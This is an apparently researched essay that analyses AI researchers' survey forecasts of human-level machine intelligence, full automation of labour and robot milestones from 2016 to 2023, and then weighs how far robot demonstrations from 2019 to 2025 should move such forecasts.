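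*F*(*t*) = (1/Γ(*k*)) ∫₀^(*t*/*θ*) *x*^(*k*−1) *e*^(−*x*) d*x*

where Γ(*k*) is the constant that makes the curve end at 100%. A shape of 1 means the same chance of success each year, as in the earlier example of the forecaster with the 7% chance. With a shape above 1, the annual chance starts near zero and rises, which suits people who think progress accumulates. A computer chooses *k* and *θ* to minimise the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers. Two numbers can't usually match three answers exactly, so the curve misses slightly. It also has to reach 100% eventually, which misrepresents anyone who thinks a robot may never do the job.

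Averaging everyone's curves is a simple way to get a group forecast, but the average doesn't distinguish each person's uncertainty from disagreement between people. If one respondent in ten is certain that HLMI will arrive within nine years and the rest rule that out, the average probability at nine years is 10%, the same as if everyone had said 10%.

Other ways of combining the curves are just as defensible and can give very different dates. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues ran a follow-up survey in 2019 and reanalysed the 2016 answers. They took the median of the curves' shape parameters and the median of their scale parameters, and drew one curve from the two medians. They chose this method because earlier research had found it more accurate and less sensitive to extreme answers.

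Combining the median shape and the median scale can still produce a forecast that hardly anyone in the group holds. Suppose three people's curves have shapes of 1, 4 and 5 and scales of 10, 2 and 8, respectively. Their median waits are about 7, 7 and 37 years. Averaging the three curves gives a group median of 11 years, but a curve with the median shape (4) and the median scale (8) has a median of 29 years.

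The choice of method changed the 2016 forecast for LEGO, one of the robot milestones, by more than ten years. According to the appendix of *Forecasting AI Progress*, the same 35 people's answers give a median date of 2024.8 if the curves are averaged and 2035.3 if the median shape and scale are used. For HLMI, the two methods give similar dates, 2061 and 2058.

### Asking 49 people again

In 2019 Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 people who had answered in 2016. They received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to usable forecasts from the first survey. They believed this was the first time anyone had resurveyed the same people about AI progress. Because these respondents had also answered in 2016 and were given the same definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a change in their forecast dates could not come from new people or a new definition.

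In a little over three years, the group's median date for HLMI moved back 14 years, from 2062 to 2076, and its probability of HLMI by 2050 fell from 31% to 18%. By the earlier reasoning about slippage, a date that moves back four years every year would suggest that people are losing confidence in current methods.

However, the change was not statistically significant. The fourteen years is also the difference between two group curves, not the typical amount by which one person's forecast moved. The two halves of the panel answered in different formats, and only one half's answers showed much of a change.

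| Median answer about HLMI | 2016 | 2019 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 17 | 20 | 27 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 47 | 40 | 27 |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 4% | 22 |
| Chance within 40 years | 22% | 10% | 22 |

The 27 people who named years hardly changed their forecasts overall, and their median wait for a 50% chance got shorter. The 22 people who gave probabilities cut them by more than half, even though each deadline was three years later than in 2016. A test of this second group gave a p-value of 0.03, which would be significant if it were the only test. But with two groups tested, there is about a 10% chance that at least one will cross the 5% threshold by luck.

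A panel of 49 people can reveal only a strong common shift in forecasts. A simple sign test counts how many people moved their dates later and ignores how far they moved them. If each person were equally likely to move either way, at least 32 of the 49 would have to move in the same direction for the test to rule out chance at the 5% level. If 60% of all the 2016 respondents had moved their dates later, a panel this small would detect it only about a quarter of the time. The share would have to be about 70% for the panel to detect it four times in five. The result is therefore weak evidence that researchers became more cautious between 2016 and 2019, and fairly good evidence that they did not shift strongly toward earlier dates.

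The matched groups for single physical tasks are tiny. Five people forecast laundry folding both times. Three of them gave years, and their median wait for a 50% chance was five years in both 2016 and 2019, so the date receded by one year per year, as in the pattern described earlier. The other two gave probabilities for the next ten years. Their answers were 30% and 90% in 2016 and 10% and 50% in 2019. Four people forecast LEGO both times, and their group date either moved six years earlier or stayed the same, depending on how the curves are combined. We can't generalise from nine answers, but some respondents were no more hopeful about laundry after watching three more years of robotics research.

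### New respondents in 2019

Alongside the panel, Zhang and colleagues surveyed a new sample of authors from the 2018 meetings of the same conferences and used 296 of the responses. The new respondents' median date for human-level AI was 2060. The same method gave 2058 for the 2016 sample, so the forecast appears stable.

But the question had become easier. Machines now had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them, whereas the old definition required them to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The sample had also shifted toward people who took their first degree in Asia, from about a third to 39% of those whose background was known. In 2016 that group had expected HLMI in 30 years and North American graduates had expected it in 74, so the shift alone might have brought the date forward by two or three years. Both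 changes should have made the forecast date earlier, but it came out slightly later. This fits with the panel's more cautious answers, although the effects of rewording a question are hard to predict.

The new sample gave earlier dates for 13 of the 18 individual milestones that both surveys covered. The largest changes were for intellectual work. The date for writing a best-selling novel moved 25 years earlier, and the date for a top score in a university mathematics contest moved 29 years earlier. The date for laundry moved two to four years later, depending on the method, to around 2026. The median dates for two new robot milestones, assembling an IKEA chair faster than a typical person and driving better than a typical person in a wide range of conditions, were both about 2029.

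Zhang and colleagues also changed the wording here. Respondents in 2016 estimated when a milestone would be feasible, while those in 2019 estimated when someone would publicly achieve it, which is easier to check. Zhang and colleagues argued that an earlier date in 2019 must reflect a real change of belief, because nothing can be achieved before it is feasible, but that a later date might reflect only the expected delay between a milestone becoming feasible and someone achieving it.

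The argument is sensible, but it doesn't make the LEGO forecast reliable, because the date moved seven years earlier by their preferred method and two years later by the original one. The 2016 question also required the robot to assemble the set with non-specialised equipment, while the 2019 question allowed specialised equipment, which should make the job much easier. The sample was different too, so the earlier LEGO date is weak evidence of progress in robotics.

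### One year's change in six years

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) used almost exactly the same questions as the 2016 survey. Between June and August that year, the group surveyed researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS and ICML. It warned against direct comparison with much of the 2019 data because Zhang and colleagues had reworded so many questions.

The median date for HLMI was 2060 in the 2022 survey, compared with 2061 in 2016. AI Impacts had first reported 2059, but Grace and colleagues later explained that the result changed after small corrections to the code and data cleaning. These corrections moved the date about as much as it had changed between the two surveys.

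The median date was the same in 2022 as in 2016, which implies that the 2022 respondents were slightly more optimistic about how soon HLMI would arrive. The 2016 group had given HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within nine years, so perhaps 6% of its probability fell in the years before 2022, which passed without HLMI. Someone who held that forecast and learned nothing else would have moved the median date a few years later, to the point where the old curve reached 53%. The 2022 respondents were mostly different people, though, and a difference this small could easily come from the sample.

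Between 2016 and 2022, language models advanced greatly, and many companies missed their dates for driverless cars. Researchers' forecasts of HLMI were far steadier over this period than the carmakers' announcements. Perhaps researchers had expected about this much progress in AI as a whole, or perhaps faster progress than expected in one area offset slower progress in another. A single median can't distinguish between these explanations.

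### Naming a year or naming a probability

Both answer formats collect points on the same curve of probability over time. Someone who thinks a robot has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years should answer "20 years" when given the probability and "50%" when given the number of years. Grace and colleagues assigned the formats at random, so any large difference between the groups must come from how the question was asked, which is called a framing effect.

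The effect is large for HLMI. In the 2023 survey, people who named years had a median wait of 17 years, while those who gave probabilities for set years had a median wait of 34. In 2016, naming a year shortened a person's median wait by about 29%, after adjusting for respondents' backgrounds. The 2019 figure was about 43%. (Zhang and colleagues reported 57%, but they read a coefficient of −0.57 on a logarithmic scale as a percentage. *e*^(−0.57) is about 0.57, a reduction of 43%.) They cautioned that the 2019 result would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of factors they tested, but the effect is unlikely to be due to chance because it also appeared in 2016 and 2023.

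Neither team claims to know why it happens or which format is more accurate, and Grace and colleagues give the two equal weight. The 2019 survey contains a clue, because Zhang and colleagues changed the waiting times for single milestones from 10, 20 and 50 years to 1, 5 and 10. These are the median answers for laundry from the two main samples:

| Format | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 5.5 | 10 |
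| Chance within 10 years | 55% | 80% |

Laundry-folding robots had become more distant according to the first row, but closer according to the second. Telephone banking, a milestone with the same description in both surveys, shows the same split. The wait for a 50% chance rose from six years to eight, while the probability within ten years rose from 40% to 90%.

A likely reason is that ten years was the nearest date offered in 2016 and the farthest in 2019. If people tend to give a low probability for the first date and a high one for the last, they will give ten years a higher probability when it comes last, which can reverse the usual direction of the framing effect. In 2019, the people who gave probabilities for laundry reached 50% at five years, while those who named years reached it at ten. Each group had only 14 to 19 people, so the laundry figures alone are weak evidence, but the same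 pattern appears for self-driving cars, with an implied wait of about eight years among people who gave probabilities and ten among those who named years.

Such sensitivity is less surprising given how people answered. The 2016 survey took 12 minutes, and AI Impacts estimated 15 minutes for the 2022 version, which asked for "current best guesses". A third of the 2016 respondents said they had thought little or very little about when something like HLMI would be developed. Many of them must have worked out a forecast on the spot, using the numbers on the form.

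Surveys that use the same mix of formats can still be compared, since the effect should shift each result by a similar amount, but comparing surveys with different formats is much riskier. The combined median in 2023 was 2047, a wait of 24 years. If another team had run the same survey but asked only for years, it would have reported a wait of about 17 years, and a newspaper could have announced that experts had moved their forecast seven years closer.

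### Tasks or occupations

Most respondents forecast HLMI, which is about tasks. A smaller group, also chosen at random, forecast the full automation of labour (FAOL), the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Since an occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks, machines that could do every task could probably do every occupation, so the two dates should be close together.

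In every survey, researchers expected full automation of labor (FAOL) much later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In 2016 the median forecast was 45 years for HLMI and 122 years for FAOL. Changes between surveys look small compared with this gap.

| What is compared | Difference in median date |
|---|---|
| HLMI, 2016 and 2022 surveys | 1 year |
| HLMI, 2016 and 2019, new respondents and an easier definition | 2 years |
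| HLMI, 2016 and 2019, the 49 matched people | 14 years |
| HLMI in 2023, naming years or giving probabilities | 17 years |
| Tasks or occupations, 2016 | 77 years |
| Tasks or occupations, 2022 | 104 years |
| Tasks or occupations, 2023 | 69 years |

Even the thirteen-year shift in the HLMI date in the 2023 survey is smaller than the gap between the two answer formats, and less than a fifth of the gap between tasks and occupations. A revision can still be meaningful, since a constant bias cancels out when the question stays the same, but nobody should treat any one of these dates as what experts believe. Katja Grace, who led the 2022 survey, acknowledged the problem in her summary of the results, which Stein-Perlman (2022) reposted as *2022 AI expert survey results*. She called it biased to leave the FAOL answers out of the headline figure of 37 years.

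Answers to the two questions can move in opposite directions. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier, while the FAOL date moved 26 years later, from about 2138 to 2164. The FAOL change is less dramatic than it sounds because the averaged curve is nearly flat that far into the future, so a few percentage points of probability can shift the year when it crosses 50% by decades.

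Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they offer several possible explanations. Respondents were told to assume that science continues without major disruption when answering the HLMI question, but not when answering the FAOL question. Their FAOL forecasts might therefore allow for wars or other disasters. This can't be the main reason, because the gap opens too early. In 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037, and few researchers can have expected science to collapse within a few years.

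Another possibility is that some people forecasting FAOL answered about adoption despite being told not to, perhaps because they expected licences and strong unions to protect some professions. The surveys can't show how many did so.

The order of the questions may matter more. Before they reach FAOL, respondents forecast when four occupations will be automated (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then name a job they expect to be among the last. In 2016 the median forecast for automating AI research was between 80 and 124 years, depending on where respondents had studied. Someone who has just said that their own job won't be automated for a century can't consistently say that all jobs will be automated in 45 years. People who forecast HLMI answer the general question without first having to consider a difficult case.

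The explanation most relevant to robots is that respondents may think of physical work when asked about occupations but forget it when asked about tasks. A machine-learning researcher could read "every task" and think of writing, coding and answering questions, but read "every occupation" and think of nurses and plumbers. Grace and colleagues mention this because of their experience testing the questions, but they have not measured it.

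Some of their own data count against the idea that manual work is the main reason for the late FAOL dates. When the 2023 respondents named a job that would be among the last to be automated, the largest category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77. Health care, which includes some physical work, came third with 56, and management and the arts completed the top five. If manual work were the main reason, we would expect far more electricians and builders on the list. However, researchers may overrate the difficulty of automating jobs like their own.

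A survey team could easily test this idea by reminding a random half of the people forecasting HLMI that "every task" includes wiring a house and lifting a patient out of bed. If their dates were decades later than the other half's, we would know that the usual HLMI forecast is largely about desk work. Without such a test, an earlier HLMI date is poor evidence that researchers expect capable robots sooner. Their answers about laundry and LEGO are more direct evidence, though the samples were small.

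## 2022 to 2023: a thirteen-year change in one year, and the smaller change for single tasks

Between 2016 and 2022, the median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by one year. In the next survey it moved by thirteen.

AI Impacts ran that survey in October 2023, as the third round of its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). It emailed researchers who had published in 2022 at NeurIPS, ICML or four other leading venues, and offered everyone $50 after a trial showed that payment increased replies. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15%. Nearly all the questions repeated the 2022 wording. Each person considered four of 39 tasks, so each task drew about 250 estimates, more than twice as many as in 2022.

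| Forecast | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2029 | 2027 | 2 years earlier |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2060 | 2047 | 13 years earlier |
| 10% chance of full automation of labour (FAOL) | 2050 | 2037 | 13 years earlier |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2164 | 2116 | 48 years earlier |

The dates for single tasks moved far less. Grace and colleagues compared the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys and found that 21 had moved earlier and 11 later. On average, the median date moved 1.0 year earlier. They give a standard error of 0.18 years, although a standard deviation of 2.0 years across 32 tasks implies about 0.35. The average differs clearly from zero either way. Of 18 tasks they compared with the first survey, 15 still had later dates than in 2016.

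### Thirteen years and one year

Part of the contrast arises because the milestones were at different distances to begin with, and a task seven years away cannot come thirteen years closer. The wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, and the wait for FAOL fell from 142 years to 93, both cuts of about 35%. The date for the typical single task moved one year earlier while about a year passed, so the wait fell from about seven years to roughly five, or a little under 30%.

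The change in HLMI also looks smaller as a probability. A smooth curve through the 2022 survey's 10% and 50% points puts the chance of HLMI by 2047 at about 35%, and the 2023 survey put it at 50%. By the movement test described earlier, a change from 35% to 50% uses up about a tenth of the initial uncertainty. A coherent forecaster could easily move that much in a year with real news.

It is less clear what the respondents were forecasting. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so it can't arrive before the last task on the list. Yet the 2023 respondents put HLMI 24 years away and solving a long-standing problem in mathematics 27 years away. They put automating a surgeon's job later than that, and an AI researcher's job later still. Different people answered the different questions, but AI Impacts assigned the questions at random. The three-year gap might be noise, but the gap for the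 two occupations is harder to dismiss. Respondents evidently did not work out their HLMI date by thinking through the hardest tasks, which is another reason not to read the thirteen-year change as a revised view of robots.

### Robot tasks and language tasks

Grace and colleagues printed the 2023 dates for only a few tasks and plotted the others on a chart, but the order of the points narrows down the unprinted dates. Laundry, for example, came just before writing a best-selling novel, which AI Impacts put at around 2030. For 2022, Alexander's essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, in the magazine Asterisk, lists the median answer for each task, but not for occupations.

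| Milestone | Median answer, 2022 | Combined forecast, 2023 | Years by which the wait shortened (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | 2027 | just before 2030 | 0.7 (−3.4 to 4.7) |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2027 | 2030 to 2033 | −0.4 (−2.6 to 1.7) |
| Win a 5 km city race on two legs | 2032 | 2030 to 2033 | 3.5 (0.3 to 6.8) |
| Do a truck driver's job | – | about 2035 | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.4) |
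| Do a surgeon's job | – | after 2050 | 5.9 (0.3 to 11.6) |
| Wire a new house | not asked | 2040 | – |

The last column compares the average wait for a 50% chance in each survey, using only people who named years, after Grace and colleagues had discarded the most extreme answers. Subtracting the first column of dates from the second would not give a valid comparison, because one column gives a median answer and the other a combined forecast. In 2016 these two measures gave dates two years apart for LEGO.

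By that measure, the wait for laundry shrank by eight months while fifteen months passed, so its expected date moved about half a year later. The waits for LEGO and truck driving grew slightly, so their dates moved more than a year later. The 5 km race and the surgeon's job, however, came closer. Both changes narrowly pass the usual 5% significance test, but with 32 tasks tested, one or two would pass by chance. Seven passed, which suggests that some of the changes are real. None of the seven would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests, so the result for the race is weak evidence on its own.

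The combined forecasts show a similar pattern. Grace and colleagues ranked 33 repeated milestones by how much earlier their dates had become. The race came ninth, while laundry, truck driving and LEGO came 30th, 31st and 32nd, among the tasks whose dates had moved later. They also write that all four occupations in the survey moved earlier, which is hard to reconcile with truck driving's rank. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI between the two surveys, and news of that kind may have offset any general optimism, though this can't be checked from the survey.

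Did robot tasks move less than language tasks? Twelve of the 32 repeated tasks are mainly about language, such as translating, transcribing speech, answering questions and writing an essay or a novel. Averaging the published changes gives these results:

| Group | Tasks | Average years by which the wait shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 12 | 2.6 |
| Physical | 3 | 1.3 |
| Games, images, music, mathematics and other | 17 | 1.0 |

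Forecasts for the physical tasks moved about half as far as those for the language tasks, but no less than those for the remaining tasks. The physical average depends heavily on the race; without it, laundry and LEGO came only 0.1 years closer. Because there are so few physical tasks, the 1.4-year difference between the physical and language shifts has a margin of error of about two years either way. It is more likely than not that researchers revised their robot dates less than their language dates, but these data can't establish that.

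Over the longer period from 2016 to 2023, the expected wait for physical tasks hardly shrank. In 2016 researchers expected a laundry-folding robot in 5.6 years, and in 2023 they still expected to wait between five and seven. In 2016 they expected machines to be able to do a truck driver's job in about 11 years, and in 2023 in about 12. In Alexander's lists of median answers, the date for laundry slipped 5.5 years between 2016 and 2022 and the date for the race slipped six, so the expected wait for both barely changed.

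Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a wait that sounds right for the difficulty of the task, such as about six years for a fairly hard one, whatever the year. If respondents did only this, every predicted date would have moved six years later between the surveys, and if they had kept to a fixed forecast, no date would have moved. The median change across all 32 tasks was three years later, halfway between the two. As we saw earlier, giving the same wait in both surveys can also be reasonable.

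House wiring was the only physical task among the seven that AI Impacts added in 2023. In the question, the robot gets a one-sentence instruction and the information a human electrician would get, such as details of the house, but no further help. Respondents put this 17 years away, more than twice as far away as laundry. The task has been in only one survey, so there is no earlier forecast to compare.

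Wiring is also one of the few tasks that respondents expected to take more than a decade. The January 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues says that all but four tasks had at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, but then lists six exceptions. The journal version of October 2025 gives the number as six. The other five are replicating a machine-learning paper, researching and writing one, proving publishable theorems, solving a famous mathematical problem and working out the physical laws of a virtual world. Respondents expected a machine to be able to produce a good machine-learning paper in 19 years, two years after a robot could wire a house.

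### ChatGPT as the cause

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, between the two surveys, and these releases are a plausible cause of the change. Alexander asked three judges to decide which milestones AI had met, and they ruled that ChatGPT had met five of them within months of the 2022 survey. Respondents to that survey had expected those five to take five, four, five, ten and nine years. People whose forecasts were that far off on several tasks had good reason to revise their other dates too, at least for similar tasks.

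The changes partly fit this explanation. Among the 32 tasks, the expected wait fell most for writing a best-selling novel (by 6.1 years) and giving good answers to questions that have no settled answer (by 5.0 years), both of which are close to what a chatbot does.

Other answers are harder to explain as careful responses to evidence. In 2022 the median respondent expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in three years. By October 2023 students were handing in ChatGPT's essays, yet the average wait had shortened by only 1.2 years. Alexander's judges thought a program had met the poker milestone in 2019, but respondents still put it in the future in 2022, and a year later they had moved it only one year closer. Some respondents may have used a stricter standard than the judges, or assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about something that already existed. But a researcher who checked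 each task against the latest systems would have cut several of these waits to roughly zero. The small, widespread cuts look more like the result of a general sense that AI was speeding up.

The survey cannot show that ChatGPT caused even the general shift, because it had no comparison group of researchers who had missed ChatGPT. During the same months, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic released their own chatbots, prominent researchers signed two public letters about the dangers of AI, and governments began to discuss regulation. Any of these could have made advanced AI feel closer, and the letters could have done so without adding evidence about what machines can do. Grace and colleagues list these events as background and don't claim to separate their effects.

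Comparing language and robot tasks is the closest thing to a control. Researchers who learned from ChatGPT that language is easier than expected should revise their dates for language tasks most and for laundry least, while those caught up in general excitement might move all their dates earlier. The 1.4-year gap is weak evidence of learning, given its margin of error. Surveying the same people every few months would be much more informative, because a sudden shift in the weeks after a release is harder to attribute to something else.

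### The wider sample

The 2023 survey included many people whom the 2022 survey had left out, but we can largely rule out the new sample as the cause of the change. Grace and colleagues compared 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two original venues, with those who had published only at the four new ones. The two groups' dates differed by three months for HLMI, about three weeks for laundry, and less than three months for LEGO, the race, truck driving and surgery. The largest difference was 6.3 years, for FAOL, whose date had moved by 48 years between the surveys.

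A change in the mix of nationalities can't explain much of the shift either. In 2023, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Even an unusually large rise in their share of the sample, such as twenty percentage points in a year, would have made the overall date only about two years earlier.

Grace and colleagues compared random samples of respondents and non-respondents, and found that researchers working in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also under-represented. This could bias the forecast date in any single year, but it would produce a change between years only if the pattern of replies had changed. AI Impacts also changed the order of some questions in 2023. That may have had some effect, since answers depend strongly on how questions are presented, but nobody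 has measured it.

### The method of aggregation

All these dates depend on how the analysts combined three answers from each person into one group forecast. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* to see how much their choices matter.

Adamczewski first examined the gamma curves that Grace and colleagues fitted to each person's answers. A curve usually misses one of the three points slightly, but in more than 15% of cases it misses badly. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which turns odds of 9 to 1 into odds of about 7,000 to 1. This happens because the scoring rule measures errors as simple differences in probability, so a miss of five percentage points counts the same near 50%, where it hardly matters, as it does near 99%, where it changes the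 forecast a lot. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points. The group forecast barely moved, apparently because most of the original fits were good enough.

Replacing the average with the median makes more difference. Grace and colleagues average everyone's probabilities for each future year, while Adamczewski takes the median. For early years, most people give a low probability and a few give a high one, which pulls the average above the median. For late years, a few doubters pull it below. The median curve therefore starts lower, rises faster and finishes higher. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that this is an improvement. He chose the median because it gives the same result whether you take the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability.

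His work also helps explain why the averaged FAOL curve is so flat that small changes in opinion can move its median by decades. When he plotted each respondent's probability of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100, based on their fitted curves, he found one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. The average of these clusters can stay close to 50% for a long time. With the original method, the chance of FAOL does not reach 80% until 2843.

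Adamczewski's most consequential choice was to treat HLMI and FAOL as two versions of the same question and pool the answers with equal weight.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adding the FAOL answers and using Adamczewski's method puts the median date 26 years later than the original HLMI forecast, which is twice the change between the two surveys. Whether to pool the HLMI and FAOL answers is debatable. People who think the questions really differ will want separate results, but readers tend to repeat only one. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the preprint. Seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, and six of those gave only the HLMI date, which is earlier.

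None of this explains the change from 2022, since Grace and colleagues used the same basic method for both surveys. Adamczewski analysed only the 2023 answers, so he doesn't show how large the change would have been under his choices. But the change appears even without fitting curves to the answers. Among people who named years, the average wait for a 50% chance of HLMI, again without the most extreme answers, fell by 12.5 years (95% interval 7.6 to 17.4).

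Respondents also disagreed widely. In Adamczewski's pooled analysis, a quarter of them gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. He suggests reporting two dates, such as the 20% and 80% points, instead of a single median year.

Another survey round could show whether the shift lasted or whether respondents were unusually excited in 2023. AI Impacts plans to use Adamczewski's code for future rounds, but Grace and colleagues still listed only the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys in their October 2025 journal article.

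### Experts on housework

Laundry is the only household chore among the 39 tasks. In *The future(s) of unpaid work* (PLOS ONE, 2023), Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues asked 65 AI experts, 29 in the UK and 36 in Japan, about 17 kinds of housework and care. The experts estimated that within ten years, machines could save an average of 39% of the time people now spend on each task.

The 39% estimate covers more than household robots. Estimates for individual tasks ranged from 21% for physical child care to 59% for grocery shopping, where ordering online can save most of the time. A share of time also counts partial automation, such as a machine washing clothes that a person still folds, whereas the ESPAI laundry question requires a robot to match a shop employee in both speed and quality. An expert could therefore consistently expect 39% of domestic work to be automatable by 2033 and no general-purpose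 home robot before 2050.

The answers varied by country and sex. On average, experts in the UK estimated that machines could do 42% of housework, and experts in Japan estimated 36%. British men were more optimistic than British women, but Japanese men were more pessimistic than Japanese women. Lehdonvirta and colleagues connect the Japanese men's answers to the unequal division of housework in Japanese homes. Each country had only about thirty experts, and each sex fewer, so chance could have produced some of these differences. If the difference between countries is real, a survey that recruited in Japan one year and in Britain the next would show a six-point rise in the share of housework that machines could do, even if no expert had changed their forecast.

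## 2019 to 2025: robot demonstrations and how far they should move a forecast

Few people can test a new robot to find out where it fails, as anyone could with ChatGPT, so forecasters learn about progress in robotics mainly from demonstrations that a laboratory or company films or stages itself. Five of the best-known demonstrations from 2019 to 2025 looked impressive on screen, but the robots differed greatly in how much they did unaided and how often they succeeded.

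### The hand and the cube

In October 2019 OpenAI released an unedited, real-time video of a robot hand solving a Rubik's Cube. Its engineers had trained the control software entirely in simulation, with a technique they called automatic domain randomisation. Training starts in a single simulated world. Whenever the software performs well enough, the system varies the cube's size, weight and friction more widely. Software that works in thousands of slightly inaccurate simulations is more likely to work on a real hand, which no simulation reproduces exactly.

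*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) reports ten trials of each version of OpenAI's system. In each trial, the hand attempted the same sequence of 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube. The trial ended early if the hand dropped the cube or spent more than about two minutes on one step. The best version completed the whole sequence twice and at least half of it six times. OpenAI therefore gave a success rate of 20% for the hardest scrambles and 60% for scrambles that need 15 turns. With only ten trials, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56% for the hardest scrambles and from 26% to 88% for the easier ones.

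The hand also relied on sensors in the cube that reported the angle of each face. When the system had to work out the angles from cameras, it never completed the full sequence and reached the halfway point only twice. A standard algorithm chose which faces to turn, so the trained software had to learn only how to turn them. Design News reported that the critic Gary Marcus objected to OpenAI's claims for this reason and because of the low success rate.

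Both facts are in OpenAI's announcement (2019), which has the same title as the paper, but many people saw only the headlines. The Next Web cites one from the Washington Post that credited the hand with learning to solve the cube on its own. It also quotes Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University, who called the research "interesting" and the publicity "weapons-grade". The physical achievement was still real. Dmitry Berenson, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, called it "a really hard problem" in MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube*.

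A year later OpenAI stopped its robotics research. Its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, quoted by VentureBeat, explained that progress was fastest in fields with plenty of data, and that robotics did not have enough.

### Robots with human operators

In January 2024, *Mobile ALOHA* (Fu, Zhao and Finn, 2024) presented a $32,000 robot from Stanford with two arms on a wheeled base. A person can control it by standing behind it, strapped to the base at the waist, and moving a second pair of arms that the robot's arms copy. This is teleoperation, even though the operator is next to the robot, and operators used it to cook a three-course meal, clean a public bathroom and do laundry.

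The robot could also do some shorter tasks alone, after learning each one from 20 to 50 human demonstrations.

| Task without an operator | Success rate | How much the starting positions varied |
|---|---|---|
| Wipe up spilled wine | 95% | Robot within a 1.5-metre square, glass within a 30 cm square |
| Call and enter a lift | 95% | Robot anywhere across a lobby 10 metres wide |
| Put pots in a cabinet | 85% | Robot by up to 10 cm, pots by up to 5 cm |
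| Rinse a pan | 80% | Pan by up to 10 cm |
| Push in five chairs | 80% | Robot by up to 10 cm |
| Fry and serve one shrimp | 40% | Robot by up to 5 cm, objects by up to 2 cm |

Most of these rates come from 20 trials, but the shrimp rate comes from five, of which two succeeded. When Fu and colleagues replayed a recording with every object back in its place, the robot always failed, so to succeed it had to watch what was happening and correct its errors. It could also usually push in two chairs that had not been part of its training. But moving the ingredients by two centimetres is a much easier test than cooking in someone else's kitchen.

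A viewer who saw the three-course meal and then heard that the robot worked "autonomously" could easily conclude that it had cooked the meal on its own, which it had not. Fu and colleagues clearly distinguish the meal from the robot's autonomous work. Tesla did not clearly separate autonomous from human-controlled behavior at its October 2024 event near Los Angeles, where its humanoid Optimus robots poured drinks and played rock, paper, scissors with guests. Elon Musk told the crowd that the robot would do household chores, mind children and eventually cost $20,000 to $30,000.

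Bloomberg's *Tesla Optimus Bots Were Remotely Operated at Cybercab Event* (2024), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that employees elsewhere had overseen many of the interactions. The robots walked without outside control. Musk had asked for them only about three weeks before the event, which left too little time to prepare the software. In one video, a robot bartender appears to admit that a human was assisting it, but Musk did not mention the human assistance in his webcast.

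Financial analysts drew different conclusions from the event. Dan Ives of Wedbush wrote that the robot was "potentially much closer to a reality" than people had thought. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management admitted he had been "fooled" but still thought the event showed the product's potential. According to Xataka On, Adam Jonas of Morgan Stanley saw no "significant progress" and believed that the robots had relied on people.

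### Folding laundry

Physical Intelligence, a robotics start-up, chose to demonstrate folding clothes, which is also a survey milestone. *π0* (2024) describes a model trained on about 10,000 hours of data from seven robot designs. With nobody steering, a two-armed robot took a crumpled garment out of a bin, folded it and added it to a stack. Crumpled clothes make the task much harder because they almost never lie the same way twice.

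The researchers ran ten trials of each complex task and gave partial credit for unfinished work. The model earned more than half the maximum score on every task. A score of one half could mean five perfect trials and five complete failures, or ten half-finished jobs, and the difference would matter a great deal to an owner. The researchers acknowledged that the model could not yet do some tasks reliably.

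*Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (2026) reports another group's later test of π0.5, a newer model from the same company, on folding trousers. π0.5 failed at least ten trials, each time at the first fold, while the group's own model succeeded in 14 of 20. Researchers may tune their own system more carefully than a competitor's, so the comparison doesn't settle which model is better. π0.5 succeeded in its first three trials and then failed seven in a row, so a video of only those first three would have shown no failures.

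By November 2025 Physical Intelligence had a model that learned from its own attempts as well as from human examples. *π∗0.6* (2025) reports a success rate above 90% for folding T-shirts and shorts within 200 seconds per garment. The rate was lower for button-up shirts, even with 500 seconds. During training, people still had to judge the robot's attempts, correct some of them and reset the scene. Other groups were still working on easier versions of the task the next year. The robot in *ReCal-VLA* (2026) had a success rate of 84% to 86% with a T-shirt that someone had placed in front of it.

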